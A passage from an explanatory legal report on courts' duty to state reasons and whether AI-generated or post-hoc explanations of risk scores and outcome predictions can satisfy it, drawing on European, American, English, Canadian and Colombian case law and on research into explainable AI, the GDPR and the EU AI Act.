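The most useful illustration is the European Court of Human Rights' *Ruiz Torija v. Spain* (1994). Eusebio Ruiz Torija had leased a bar in Madrid since 1960. In 1988 his landlord sued to evict him, arguing that having someone else's gaming machines in the bar amounted to unauthorised subletting. Ruiz Torija denied this and added, at the end of his defence, that the landlord had missed a fifteen-year time limit for suing. The first court rejected the subletting argument without discussing the time limit. The appeal court accepted the argument and ordered the eviction, also without discussing the time limit.

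The Strasbourg judges found a violation of Article 6 by eight votes to one. They accepted that a court need not answer every argument in detail, and that how much it must write depends on the type of decision and the circumstances. But Ruiz Torija had argued clearly, in writing and with evidence, that the landlord had sued too late, and if that was right, the appeal court would have had to dismiss the claim. The Spanish government replied that the appeal court had rejected this argument by implication. The Strasbourg judges disagreed, because a time limit is a different kind of legal question from subletting. Nobody could tell whether the appeal court had rejected the argument or overlooked it.

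The judges left it to the Spanish courts to decide whether the argument was correct, so a short rejection might have satisfied Article 6 even if it misread the Spanish rule. Ruiz Torija won, but he received only one million pesetas towards his costs. He had also claimed nearly 30 million for his losses, and the judges awarded nothing for these because they would not speculate about what the appeal court would have decided.

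The European Court of Human Rights established in *Hadjianastassiou v. Greece* (1992) that reasons must also arrive in time for the losing party to use them. A Greek military court had convicted an air force officer of disclosing military secrets. According to an account of an earlier stage of the case on the legal database Lexploria, he had five days to appeal and had not yet received the text of the decision. He could only allege in general terms that the court had misapplied the law, and the Court of Cassation rejected his appeal as too vague. The European Court found a violation because a court must state its grounds clearly enough for a defendant to appeal effectively.

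EU law is similar. In *Trade Agency v. Seramico* (2012), Latvian courts had to decide whether to enforce an English default judgment that contained no reasons. The Court of Justice held that they could refuse only if, after considering the proceedings as a whole, they found that the judgment was a manifest and disproportionate breach of the defendant's right to a fair trial under Article 47 because the defendant had no effective way to appeal.

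Other rulings leave judges still more room, sometimes allowing a court to meet the duty to give reasons by endorsing the lower court's reasoning. The Consultative Council of European Judges, an advisory body, recommended in 2008 that reasons be clear, consistent and free from contradictions. Its recommendations are not binding, and neither European court has adopted them as the legal standard.

### Verdicts without reasons

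Juries usually give no reasons for their verdicts, and the Strasbourg court has had to decide whether that is compatible with Article 6. In 2004 an assize court in Liège sentenced Richard Taxquet to 20 years in prison for murdering a Belgian minister of state and trying to murder the minister's companion. The jury had only answered "yes" to four questions from the presiding judge, according to the French case note *Motivation des arrêts d'assises* (2011).

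A first ruling by the European Court of Human Rights in Taxquet's favour seemed to threaten jury trials across Europe. Solicitors Journal's *Judge and jury* reports that an Irish judge announced he would ask a jury for its reasons, and dropped the plan only after both the prosecution and the defence objected. In *Taxquet v. Belgium* (2010), the Grand Chamber, the court's highest formation, took a narrower view, ruling that jurors need not give reasons if other safeguards, such as precise questions from the judge, allow the accused to understand the verdict. Belgium still lost, because the four questions in this case were too brief to show which evidence had persuaded the jury.

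Judges disagree about how far these safeguards can replace a jury's reasons. In *Lhermitte v. Belgium* (2016), the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights found them adequate for a woman whose jury had not explained why it considered her guilty and criminally responsible. The joint dissent argued that her trial did not meet the requirements in *Taxquet*.

Some countries had compromised by letting the jury reach the verdict and having judges who took no part in its deliberations write the reasons, an arrangement that resembles a post-hoc explanation. A concurring opinion in *Taxquet* questioned whether such reasons reflect the jurors' opinion, or give the accused any more clarity than a bare verdict. The same doubt applies when a language model writes an argument for another program's score.

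### What the duty is for

Victoria Hendrickx, a legal researcher at KU Leuven, distinguishes between a formal and a substantive duty to state reasons. A formal duty requires a court to give reasons but does not test whether they are correct. A substantive duty also sets a standard for their quality, and she finds examples in Brazil and Mexico. The European duty is formal, so a language model's draft like the landlord's can meet it even though the substance is wrong.

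Hendrickx (2024), in *The Judicial Duty to State Reasons in the Age of Automation*, identifies three aims of the judicial duty to state reasons: legitimacy, transparency and accountability. Judges in many countries are not elected, and reasons support their legitimacy by showing that they decide according to law and not personal preference. Reasons make a decision transparent, so the parties can see how the court reached it and whether an appeal is worthwhile. They serve accountability because a judge who expects others to examine her reasons is less free to decide arbitrarily and has a stronger incentive to think carefully.

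Kochan (2026), in *The Declaration of Independence as Kindling the American Culture of Reason-Giving*, adds that reasons commit the person who gives them. If the judge in the VAT case writes that signed delivery notes are sufficient proof of delivery, the next importer with signed notes can hold her to it, whereas an 82 per cent score creates no such commitment.

A judgment can meet the European minimum and still do little for these aims. The reasons in Spamann and Klöhn's experiment left out what seems to have influenced the judges, but they could still pass the test in *Ruiz Torija* if they addressed the decisive arguments. In European cases on incomplete reasons, courts seldom need to ask whether the stated reasons were the real ones. Courts have had to face that question more directly when the reasons were given after the decision.

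### When an authority changes its explanation

American judges have no general legal duty to give reasons, as Kochan notes, but they hold government agencies strictly to the reasons the agencies give. The rule comes from *SEC v. Chenery* (1943). The managers of a utility holding company had bought preferred shares while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was considering how to reorganise the company. The SEC refused to let them exchange those shares for stock in the new company on the same terms as other investors, relying on court rulings about managers' duties to shareholders.

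The Supreme Court found that those rulings did not prohibit the purchases. The SEC's lawyers tried to defend the order with a different argument, based on the agency's experience with reorganisations. The Court refused to consider that argument because the SEC had not based its decision on it. Congress had entrusted the decision to the agency, and judges who upheld the order for their own reasons would be making the decision in its place.

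The SEC then reconsidered the case, reached the same result based on its own experience, and won in the Supreme Court in 1947. An agency can therefore replace its reasons, but it has to make the decision again. Courts are treated more leniently, since the 1943 opinion repeats the established rule that an appeal court should uphold a lower court's correct result even if the judge gave a wrong reason for it.

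English law allows public authorities to clarify their reasons but not to replace them. In *R v Westminster City Council, ex parte Ermakov* (1995), a man who had come from Greece with his family asked the council for housing, saying they had left because relatives were harassing them. The council wrote that he had made himself homeless intentionally and that it was not satisfied the harassment had happened. When he challenged the decision in court, the housing officer gave a different reason, that the family could reasonably have stayed in Greece even if his account was true.

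The Court of Appeal quashed the decision. An authority may use later evidence to explain ambiguous wording or, exceptionally, to correct a slip such as a missing word, but it may not fundamentally alter the reasons it gave. The judges feared that a looser rule would encourage careless decisions, since officials could wait for a lawsuit and then improve their reasons with a lawyer's help.

### When a judge explains a verdict months later

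The Canadian cases concern judges, so they are closer to the situation of a court that uses AI. In *R. v. Teskey* (2007), the trial judge adjourned several times, then found Leo Teskey guilty of aggravated assault and other charges without giving reasons. He promised to give them soon, but he released them 11 months later, after Teskey had appealed. The Supreme Court of Canada overturned the convictions by six votes to three (CTV News, *Beating victim's wife upset over new trial*).

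The majority presumed that a judge's written reasons reflect the reasoning that led to the verdict. A defendant can rebut this presumption with strong evidence that would lead a reasonable person to suspect otherwise. Delay alone is not enough, but this judge had also visibly struggled to reach a verdict on evidence that required detailed analysis. He had not responded to repeated requests for his reasons, and the reasons he eventually gave referred to events after the verdict. According to OJEN's *Top Five 2007*, a teaching summary by a Canadian legal education network, the Court could not reasonably be confident that the reasons reflected how he had reached the verdict.

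This rule guards against two dangers. A judge who has already announced a verdict may search the evidence for whatever supports it. And if the reasons are unconnected to the verdict, the appeal court reviews an argument the judge did not rely on, and does not review the real basis of the conviction.

The rule also applies to acquittals. In *R. v. Cunningham*, 2011 ONCA 543, the Ontario Court of Appeal considered written reasons that a judge issued more than two years after acquitting the defendant. Justice Doherty started from the same presumption and found it rebutted because of the delay and other factors.

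The same court returned to the problem on 30 July 2026 in *R. v. Qita*. The details come from Rebel News' *Justice Watch*, a series openly critical of Canadian judges. Wissam Qita, an immigration consultant, faced charges over his sponsorship of nine Syrian refugees, including allegations that he took settlement funds from applicants and made false statements to the immigration authorities. After a 25-day trial, the judge found him guilty on ten counts in March 2022 and promised reasons within two to three weeks. She issued them more than nine months later. She described those months as part of her deliberations, which suggested that she was still deciding whether he was guilty after she had convicted him.

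About 75 per cent of the final text was substantially the same as an earlier ruling on a motion for a directed verdict. On such a motion, a judge decides only whether the evidence could support a conviction, not whether it proves guilt beyond reasonable doubt. The appeal judges saw nothing inherently wrong with reusing that analysis, but the reuse made it harder to understand why the rest had taken so long. They found five of the *Teskey* factors present and ordered a new trial. They stressed that they were not questioning the trial judge's integrity, since it was enough that an informed observer would see the reasons as an after-the-fact justification.

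The Canadian courts treat the writing of reasons as evidence of how the judge decided. Hill (2026) remarks that most people regard it as a formality once the decision is made. Hill's article, *Ontario Court of Appeal decision shines light on often overlooked truth*, is dated 4 August and is probably about this judgment.

### Three ways to use a program

Judges developed these rules without AI-generated explanations in mind, so this analysis of how the rules might apply is not settled law. Suppose that in the VAT case the tax authority argues both that the supplier never delivered the goods and that the importer claimed the deduction too late. The program gives the importer an 82 per cent chance of winning. The judge can use the program in three ways.

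**The judge reads the prediction and reasons independently.** She studies the file and writes her own judgment. The European duty to give reasons applies to her text, so compliance depends on whether she answers both arguments, not on the quality of the program's explanation. If the program highlights only the delivery notes and she focuses on them too, she may overlook the time limit and repeat the Madrid appeal court's mistake.

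In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a COMPAS risk score at sentencing, but required them to explain which other factors independently supported the sentence. This ensures that the sentence has a basis apart from the score, but doesn't rule out the score's influence, because a judge who started from the score can usually find other factors that point the same way. Philosophers disagree about whether it matters that the score helped cause the sentence if the other factors justify it.

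**She adopts a generated draft.** The program writes the reasons before the judge decides, and she signs them with few changes. The Supreme Court of Canada considered a similar practice in *Cojocaru v. British Columbia Women's Hospital* (2013), where the trial judge had copied 321 of the judgment's 368 paragraphs from the winning side's submissions. The Court disapproved of extensive copying but held that it does not, by itself, rebut the presumption of judicial integrity. The losing party must show that a reasonable person would conclude the judge had not considered the issues for herself.

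By that standard, a judge could probably adopt much of a generated draft as long as she checked it. But if she didn't check it, the losing party would find that much harder to prove. The hospital's lawyers could compare the judgment with their opponents' submissions and count the copied paragraphs, while the tax authority's lawyer normally has no access to the draft. The hospital had also been able to answer those submissions at trial, whereas nobody has argued against the program's draft before it becomes the judgment.

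The European rule that a court may endorse a lower court's reasoning offers only limited support for the practice. The parties have read the lower court's judgment and can explain on appeal what is wrong with it. If the draft overlooks the argument about the time limit, the judge does not correct the omission by signing it.

**She relies on the score and has a program add the reasons.** The judge accepts the 82 per cent figure, decides for the importer, and then asks a language model to write the judgment. If the text answers both arguments, it may well meet the European minimum. Under the Canadian rule, this is the most vulnerable of the three uses. In *Qita*, an observer could only suspect that the judge had worked out her reasons after the verdict, but here a log of the judge's requests would prove it. A judge who writes her reasons late may remember why she decided the case, but the language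 model has no access to her thinking or, if the predictor is opaque, to the basis of the score.

Yet the Canadian test might fail to detect this use. The signs of after-the-fact reasoning in *Teskey*, such as broken promises and unanswered requests, were mostly side effects of slow work. A language model can write the reasons in a minute, so the judge can announce them with the verdict. Without the log, they look more prompt and orderly than the reasons of a conscientious judge who takes three weeks to write them.

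*Chenery* and *Ermakov* would apply to a different version, in which a tax office rejects a claim because of a score and produces an explanation only when the importer sues. An American court would refuse to uphold the rejection for a reason the office had not relied on. An English court would let the office clarify an ambiguous sentence, but not replace "the program rated this claim as high-risk" with a new argument about delivery notes. Neither rule would easily apply to an authority that has the program write the argument first and then issues the decision. Auditors who use AssertIA already work in roughly this order.

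### What courts have decided so far

The closest ruling on generative AI comes from Colombia. Hendrickx describes how a judge in Cartagena asked ChatGPT legal questions in 2023, in a case about healthcare benefits for an autistic child. The Constitutional Court found in judgment T-323 of 2024 that ChatGPT had not replaced the judge, because he had consulted it only after reaching his decision and giving his own reasons for it.

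The late timing that counts against Canadian judges therefore helped the Colombian judge. The two positions are compatible because both courts looked at whether the judge's own reasoning came before the result. In Cartagena it did, and ChatGPT's answers were added afterwards. A judge who adopted a score and then generated the reasons could not use the same defence.

Other judges have used ChatGPT for work closer to the decision. Hendrickx mentions an Indian judge who asked it for a summary of the case law to help justify a refusal of bail, an English appeal judge who used it to write part of a judgment, and a Dutch court that asked it factual questions to calculate damages. In a UNESCO survey she cites, between 6 and 9 per cent of the judges questioned used a chatbot for work at least weekly.

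No court appears to have ruled on whether Article 6, Article 47 or the test in *Teskey* is satisfied when the reasons for a score are generated after a judge has relied on it. A litigant can raise that question only if she learns that the judge relied on a score, and the European courts do not currently interpret the duty to state reasons as requiring the judge to tell her. Hendrickx has explored whether a stricter duty should require that disclosure.

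## The dispute over whether an unfaithful explanation can justify a decision

Lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether a litigant loses anything by never learning about the score behind a judgment that gives sound legal reasons. An invented case illustrates most of their disagreements.

A court must decide whether to keep a man in custody until his trial for burglary. He has two earlier convictions for theft and lives in the south of the city. A program estimates the chance that he will reoffend before the trial, and recommends detention if that chance is 50 per cent or higher. For men facing the same charge, its estimate depends on postcode and criminal record.

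| | No earlier convictions | Two earlier convictions |
|---|---|---|
| Lives in the north | 20% | 25% |
| Lives in the south | 60% | 65% |

The program estimates the man's risk at 65 per cent, so it recommends detention. His postcode is what puts him over the threshold. He would still be above it with a clean record, but far below it with a northern address. Yet the explanation on the judge's screen is "high risk because of criminal record". Any lawyer would accept the convictions as relevant, but an address is a bad reason to lock someone up, and it may stand in for poverty or ethnic origin.

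### Sound reasons, whatever their origin

Judges do not always reason their way to a result either. In 1929 the American federal judge Joseph Hutcheson described studying a case and then waiting for a hunch about the right outcome. The philosopher Richard Wasserstrom later distinguished how a judge reaches a conclusion from how she justifies it. On this view, a hunch is harmless if her written argument holds up, just as a mathematician may guess a theorem before proving it. The influence of the man's postcode in the detention case would likewise be harmless if two convictions for theft, with the rest of the file, are legally enough to keep him in custody.

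Nobody can trace what happened in a judge's brain, but as Porębski (2024) notes in *Looking for the Right Paths to Use XAI in the Judiciary*, the law still expects her to declare her motives. Zerilli and co-authors, whose 2019 article Metikoš and van Domselaar discuss, call it a double standard to demand more of software. A judge's upbringing or mood may affect a ruling without appearing in it, but litigants argue about the reasons she gave. The sociologist Elena Esposito argued similarly in 2022 that people explain themselves without exposing their thought processes, so an algorithm's explanation only has to make sense to the person who receives it. Olsen and co-authors propose holding machine and human reasons to the same standard.

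*Algorithmic explainability and legal reasoning* argues that because someone has to translate norms and facts into data before an algorithm can use them, someone should also translate the output back into a legal justification that applies norms to facts. LEXplain, a project at the University of Bergen, studies how software might support this kind of justification. According to the university's *LEXplain explained*, the researchers want to combine language models with knowledge drawn from legislation and legal practice, while officials keep control of the decision. They focus on public administration, not courts, and in July 2025 the project page still described aims but no findings.

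"Translation" is a misleading word for this step, though, because a translator starts with a text that already has a meaning. A score based on an address contains no legal rule and no finding about the man's past, so whoever "translates" it has to write an argument from scratch and could equally write one for his release.

Courts also look behind stated reasons when they have grounds to. A higher court will set aside a bribed judge's decision even if the written judgment is impeccable. An employer who dismisses a woman because she is pregnant cannot justify the dismissal by proving that she was often late. The Canadian rule on late reasons reflects a similar concern about how the judge actually decided. Wasserstrom's distinction works well for an honest hunch, but it is little help to the man in custody if the law forbids the hidden cause.

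### Models that people can read

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, concludes that a separate explanation of an opaque model must sometimes be wrong, because a completely faithful explanation would be identical to the model and the court could use it instead. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong about one defendant in ten, and nobody can tell which defendants those are.

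Even an explanation that matches every prediction may be based on the wrong features. Rudin gives the example of COMPAS, an American risk-scoring tool. ProPublica approximated its scores with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin objects that COMPAS seems to be non-linear and may not depend on race except through race's correlation with age and criminal history. If so, the mistake is the reverse of the one in the detention case, because ProPublica's model included an objectionable feature that COMPAS did not use. Rudin prefers to call such approximations "summaries of predictions".

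Her alternative is a model that people can read in the first place. An algorithm called CORELS searched the data for if-then patterns and produced a list of three rules that use only age and the number of past crimes. Rudin reports that this list predicts reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 items of information about each person. The length of that questionnaire is itself a source of error. If a clerk enters each item wrongly 1 per cent of the time, and the mistakes are independent, the share of questionnaires with at least one mistake is

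$$1 - 0.99^{130} \approx 0.73$$

Judges can also see what a readable model leaves out. COMPAS does not factor in how serious the current charge is, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this. A judge with the three rules in front of her would see at once that she has to weigh the seriousness of the charge herself.

Rudin denies that readable models are generally less accurate. When she and her colleagues predicted failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms they compared on a fixed set of data differed in accuracy by at most 1 per cent. They gained much more by reading the results to find and correct errors in the data. She concedes that some high-stakes task might need a black box, but says she has not encountered such a task.

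Her evidence is strongest for data in columns with meaningful headings, such as age and number of convictions. A list of three rules cannot draft a judgment from a case file, and Metikoš and van Domselaar point out that a strict demand for interpretable models might keep language models out of court altogether. A readable rule can also be unjust. If the detention program were a single line that added 40 points for a southern address, everyone could understand it, but it would still be unjust. Even the rule list uses age, an awkward reason to treat a young man more harshly, since courts often see youth as grounds for leniency. A readable rule gives the defence lawyer something to challenge, which is a large improvement on a screen that mentions only the record, but a decision is not justified just because its rule is readable.

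Porębski would make the demand depend on the branch of law. He rejects unexplained black boxes in every kind of case, and in criminal law he would allow only inherently interpretable models. A criminal court must resolve remaining doubts in favour of the accused, and an approximate explanation leaves doubt about whether the software worked properly in his case. In theory, such doubts could lead to acquittals. Speed matters more in civil law, and a losing party usually risks only money. Poland already makes a similar distinction for online hearings, which it has broadly allowed in civil trials since 2020, while restricting remote participation in criminal ones. Porębski's argument applies less directly to the detention program, because the rule about doubts concerns guilt and the program estimates future conduct. The severity of the consequences is the better argument for strictness there.

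### An explanation that suits its provider

An engineer debugging a model wants to know what it really does, but a bank that has refused a loan has less reason to be candid, because the customer may use the explanation to sue. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) call the engineer's situation cooperative and the bank's adversarial, and they note that explanations of bail and sentencing decisions may also be adversarial. They argue that a provider with an interest in the outcome can choose among many post-hoc explanations without anyone noticing.

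The detention program has only two features, and it already offers such a choice. A method that divides a score among features has to start from some comparison case. Suppose the vendor compares the man with a northern defendant who has no convictions and a score of 20 per cent. His 45 extra points then consist mostly of his address:

$$65 - 20 = 40\ (\text{address}) + 5\ (\text{record})$$

If the vendor compares him with a southern defendant who has no convictions, the address disappears:

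$$65 - 60 = 0\ (\text{address}) + 5\ (\text{record})$$

Both calculations are correct. A vendor worried about a discrimination claim will prefer the southern comparison, because it lets the vendor truthfully report that the record accounts for the whole difference. Systems with dozens of features, like those Bordt and colleagues have in mind, offer far more comparisons to choose from.

Bordt and colleagues argue that an outside examiner who tries to catch this by testing the explanations can at best check whether each one is consistent with the decision it accompanies. If she has enough access to do more, she would learn more by testing the decisions directly. In the detention case, she would change the address and see whether the recommendation changed.

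A court could reduce the vendor's freedom by fixing the method and the comparison case in advance for every defendant. Unlike the bank, a judge does not profit from detaining anyone and may want to know about the software's faults. Both points weaken the charge of manipulation, but the ambiguity remains because somebody still has to decide which comparison is right. The vendor may also know the prescribed method when it builds the model. Bordt and colleagues conclude that anyone who deploys a black box gains considerable discretion, which neither explanations nor regulation can remove completely. A court unwilling to grant that discretion would have to forbid the black box.

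### What reasons do to the person who gives them

In *The Case Against Explainability*, Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023) argue that legal reason-giving works mainly because having to write reasons pushes a human decision-maker, such as a judge, to decide carefully. They identify four functions of reason-giving and compare what reasons achieve in law with what explanations of software can achieve for the people the software affects.

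| Function of reasons in law | Their finding on explanations of software |
|---|---|
| Making the decision better and more just | Largely fails, because a program feels no pressure to be careful |
| Helping people challenge the decision | Fails for now, because the output is a clue that an expert has to interpret, and it may be unreliable |
| Respecting the judge and the litigant as people who act for reasons | Lost for the decision-maker, and doubtful for the person affected |
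| Strengthening the decision-maker's authority | Succeeds, perhaps better than human reasons do |

They worry more about the success than the failures. They cite research in which people complied more readily with a request after a computer gave them an empty justification. They also cite a 2017 review of several hundred papers on explanations, which found that interest in showing how systems work had levelled off or declined, while interest in gaining users' trust and persuading them had grown. Yamada (2023), in *Judicial Decision-Making and Explainable AI (XAI)*, similarly distinguishes understanding an algorithm from having confidence in it, and warns that a mistake that looks correct at first is likely to take effect before anyone finds it. In the detention case, the man knows he has a record, so he may find the explanation believable and not appeal.

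But Wasserman Rozen and colleagues are mainly discussing software that replaces a human decision-maker. In court the judge still signs the order, so the pressure remains if she writes the reasons or at least works through them. Their claim that algorithms make no use of explanations is also dated, since a language model's chain of thought can influence its answer, if often only weakly. A faithful explanation can also help a litigant more than they allow. If the screen had named the postcode, the defence lawyer would not have needed an expert to see what was wrong. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues acknowledge that they offer no alternative to explanations.

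### Forecasts as legal reasons

Pasquale and Cashwell, and separately Bex and Prakken, object that a prediction based on past outcomes is not a legal reason, a problem that even a perfectly faithful explanation would not solve. If a program gives the importer in the VAT case an 82 per cent chance of winning, the judge learns something about how courts behave but nothing about whether this supplier delivered these goods. A lawyer can use the forecast to advise a client on whether to settle, but the judge cannot use it in the same way because it predicts the ruling she still has to make.

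Relying on forecasts could also entrench mistakes. If courts have wrongly rejected claims from importers with new suppliers, the program will predict more rejections. Judges who follow it will then add rejections to the data for the next version, and the mistake will look better supported.

A forecast can still be useful to a judge who does not treat it as a reason for her decision. Consistency matters in law, and a forecast that contradicts her draft may alert her to a line of cases she has missed. She would then cite those cases rather than the forecast.

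The detention case is harder to dismiss on this ground because the program predicts what the man will do, not what the court will do. Judges who decide on detention often have to assess the risk of reoffending, so a prediction of conduct can be legally relevant evidence. The dispute is then over which facts may count towards the estimate. A postcode is harder to defend than past convictions because it mostly reflects the conduct of the man's neighbours rather than his own.

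### Arguments that the parties can attack

Prajescu and Confalonieri, in *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI*, think explanations for courts should take the form of arguments. A judge listens to both sides before she gives reasons, and even a thorough fixed explanation would leave the losing side no chance to reply. They therefore represent a dispute as a network of statements, and one version includes acceptance conditions like those in the Article 6 tree.

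In one of their examples, Adam has injured Bob and claims self-defence. The network treats Adam as in immediate danger if Bob threatened him with a weapon and did not try to walk away. It treats Adam's force as excessive if he kept attacking while Bob walked away, or if Bob's injuries were far worse than Adam's. Adam is liable if he used excessive force, was not in immediate danger and has no valid claim of self-defence. If all the evidence is accepted, including that Bob tried to leave, Adam is liable.

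Bob's lawyer can change one fact and work out what follows. If Bob never tried to leave, Adam was in immediate danger, and the published conditions then accept self-defence however much force Adam used. The example is based on Italian law, which requires self-defence to be proportionate to the threat, so the condition is wrong. A lawyer can prove this by hand, which is a real advantage over being given only a percentage.

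However, the researchers built all the paper's example networks by hand, and none explains a trained model. If such a network were used alongside an opaque detention program, it would have the same weakness as the precedent game, because winning the argument would not change the program's score. Prajescu and Confalonieri expect argumentation to force a model to reason in a structured way, but it would do so only if the arguments determined the output.

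### What a fair procedure is for

Metikoš and van Domselaar trace part of the disagreement to different theories of procedural justice, which explain why a court should hear litigants. They apply four of these theories to explanations of judicial AI.

| Theory | Why litigants should be able to contest the software | Does the explanation have to be faithful? |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | It can reduce the cost of wrong decisions | Preferably, if the benefit exceeds the expense |
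| Dworkinian | People have a right to win if the law is on their side | Yes, but not if this makes decisions less accurate |
| Dignitarian | Litigants are rational people who should take part in decisions about them | No, a plausible approximation can be enough |
| Relational | Courts should treat litigants as equals and listen to them | No, if the procedure conveys respect and impartiality |

The utilitarian version comes from Richard Posner, who wanted procedures to minimise the total cost of wrong decisions and of the procedure itself. Suppose a readable detention program costs a court €300,000 a year more than an opaque one, and each wrongful detention costs society €10,000. The readable program is worth buying if its explanations help defendants prevent more than 30 wrongful detentions a year. An unfaithful explanation that leads every lawyer to focus on the criminal record will prevent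 few of them.

Under Ronald Dworkin's theory, savings elsewhere cannot offset a court's wrongful detention of a person, because that person suffers a moral harm separate from his distress. But Dworkin did not think anyone has a right to the most accurate procedure money can buy, and he left the level of spending to democratic decision.

Dignitarian theories come closest to the view that good reasons suffice. On these theories, the man must be able to debate the reasons the judge gives for relying on the program, though Metikoš and van Domselaar add that nobody may simply invent an explanation. Relational theories draw on research into how people experience courts, and some of their supporters hold that an authority can convey trustworthiness without being completely honest. This concession is dangerous because the man might receive a polite, comprehensible account of his criminal record and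 feel that the court had listened, yet remain in custody because of his address. Metikoš warns of explanations that work as "procedural sedatives".

Metikoš and van Domselaar nevertheless build on the relational theory, because it takes account of how much money, time and knowledge litigants have. They add that litigants who contest the software must have a practical chance of correcting its errors, so they call for specific, faithful explanations from interpretable systems, even if some accuracy is lost. They suggest that litigants who can find errors may improve the decisions enough to make up for this loss. This is plausible, but they offer no measurements, and it depends on litigants getting enough help to use the explanations.

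### How far the comparison with judges goes

Whether the criminal record is enough on its own depends on whether the law requires detention or only permits it. If two convictions made detention compulsory, the man would be in custody whatever the program recommended, and his postcode would have made no difference. More often the law permits detention without requiring it. The judge could then lawfully have released him, and his postcode may have decided the outcome. The criminal record shows that detention was allowed, but not why he was detained when he could have been released. The same may be true when a human judge is in a bad mood, so the comparison with human judges is fair up to this point.

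The justification becomes weaker when the court considers other defendants. A reason is supposed to apply to everyone in the same position. If two convictions for theft justify detention in the south of the city, they should also justify it in the north, where the program gives a score of 25 per cent and recommends release. Given 200 men with the same charge and record, half from each side of the city, the program would recommend detaining the 100 from the south and releasing the 100 from the north. Each southern file would contain the same plausible explanation, so someone who read only one file would not notice the difference in treatment.

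Judges can be biased in this way too, as Spamann and Klöhn's experiment suggests, but the program is much easier to test. Anyone with access can enter a northern address and see the score fall from 65 to 25 per cent, whereas a judge asked to decide the same case again would remember it. It is reasonable to ask more of software than of judges, even if this is a double standard, when software can easily be given a test that people cannot.

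Writing the opinion also tested Hutcheson's hunch. American judges sometimes say that an opinion "won't write", meaning that they cannot find an honest argument for the result they had in mind, and they may then change the result. A language model will nearly always produce a justification for detention or release, whichever it is told to justify, so the fact that it produced one is no evidence that the result is right.

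Only someone who could decide otherwise can restore that check. The judge might read the file before looking at the score and ask herself whether she would detain a northern man with the same two thefts. If she would not, she should release this defendant. If she would, and says so in her order, his criminal record has become her own reason, even if the program's explanation suggested it, and the next defendant can hold her to it. If she signs because the score is 65 per cent, nobody has adopted the reason on the screen. A court could check for this by picking out the cases in which the program recommended detention for people with almost no criminal history. A judge who followed all those recommendations and cited the defendant's criminal record each time was probably relying on the score.

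## Rights to an explanation and the means to contest a system

The man in custody needs to know that there was a score before he can ask whether his judge followed it, and he can insist on an answer only if the law requires someone to give one. European law provides two rights to an explanation, one in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and one in the AI Act.

### Automated decisions under the GDPR

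Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Article 15 entitles that person to meaningful information about the logic involved. Scholars argued for years over whether this amounts to a right to an explanation, until the EU's Court of Justice decided *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. In that case, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit rating, and the credit agency would not fully explain how it had calculated the rating.

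The judges recognised "a genuine right to an explanation" and, Metikoš and van Domselaar report, said its main purpose was to let people contest the decision. The agency had to explain in plain language which personal data it had used and how. Handing over the algorithm would not be enough, since few customers could understand it, but showing how different data would have changed the result might be. If the agency considered the details a trade secret, it had to submit them to the authority or court handling the dispute, which would decide how much the customer could see.

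An explanation of this kind would expose the fault in the detention program by showing the man that a northern address would have lowered his estimate from 65 to 25 per cent. He cannot claim such an explanation under the GDPR, because criminal courts process data under a separate directive. In any case, a judge signed his order, so the decision was not solely automated. The importer in the VAT case cannot use the GDPR either, because it is a company and the GDPR protects only people.

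A decision may still count as automated even if a judge signs it. European data protection authorities expect the person who reviews an automated result to have the authority and competence to change it, and a judge who signs every draft unread might fail that test. The Court of Justice also held in 2023 that a credit score can be the automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A litigant in a civil case could argue the same about a score that her judge always follows. But she would have to prove how the judge used the score, which is what she wanted the court to explain. She also cannot turn to the data protection authority, because the GDPR bars it from supervising courts acting in their judicial capacity.

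### Which court systems the AI Act covers

Article 86 of the AI Act applies when a deployer (the person or body using a system) bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, even if the decision is not solely automated. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk.

For courts, the relevant category is in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses. As worded on the legislation site Springlex (2024), it covers systems meant to help judges research and interpret the facts and the law, and apply the law to the case. Hendrickx asked whether the "and" joining these two tasks means a system must do both. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* states that one is enough and gives examples.

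| What the system does | Classification |
|---|---|
| Drafts a judgment, or a decision in a small claims case | High-risk |
| Analyses the facts, selects precedents and suggests how they apply | High-risk |
| Groups similar cases and proposes text for the decision | High-risk |
| Sorts incoming claims by type | Exempt, as a narrow procedural or preparatory task |
| Improves the style of a judgment without changing its content | Exempt, because a person has already done the work |
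| Compares a judge's draft with the file and lists facts that it does not address | Exempt, if it does not suggest how to resolve them |
| Transcribes hearings | Outside the category |
| Builds a chronology from the evidence and finds passages in it | Outside the category, if it draws no conclusions |

By these examples, the Dutch pilot that helps judges write criminal verdicts would be high-risk, while most of what the German system OLGA does would not. The examples don't include a program that only predicts outcomes, as ADELE does. Such a program is probably high-risk too, because it estimates how a court would apply the law to the claims that a judge enters. A reoffending score used by a judge would be hard to exempt, because the Act's exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people.

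The treatment of chronologies is too lenient. If a program leaves a tenant's email out of its chronology of a deposit dispute, the judge may never read the email, and the omission could decide the case. Yet the tenant would have no right to an explanation under Article 86.

The company that supplies a system decides for itself whether the exemption applies, which Hendrickx considers an easy way around the Act. A recent amendment made these decisions harder to check by deleting the requirement that a company claiming the exemption register a short summary of its grounds. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amending regulation.

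The Commission's classifications are also provisional. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, the Commission presented its draft guidelines on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 June, with no timetable for adoption. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that they are not binding and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

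### What a court would have to explain

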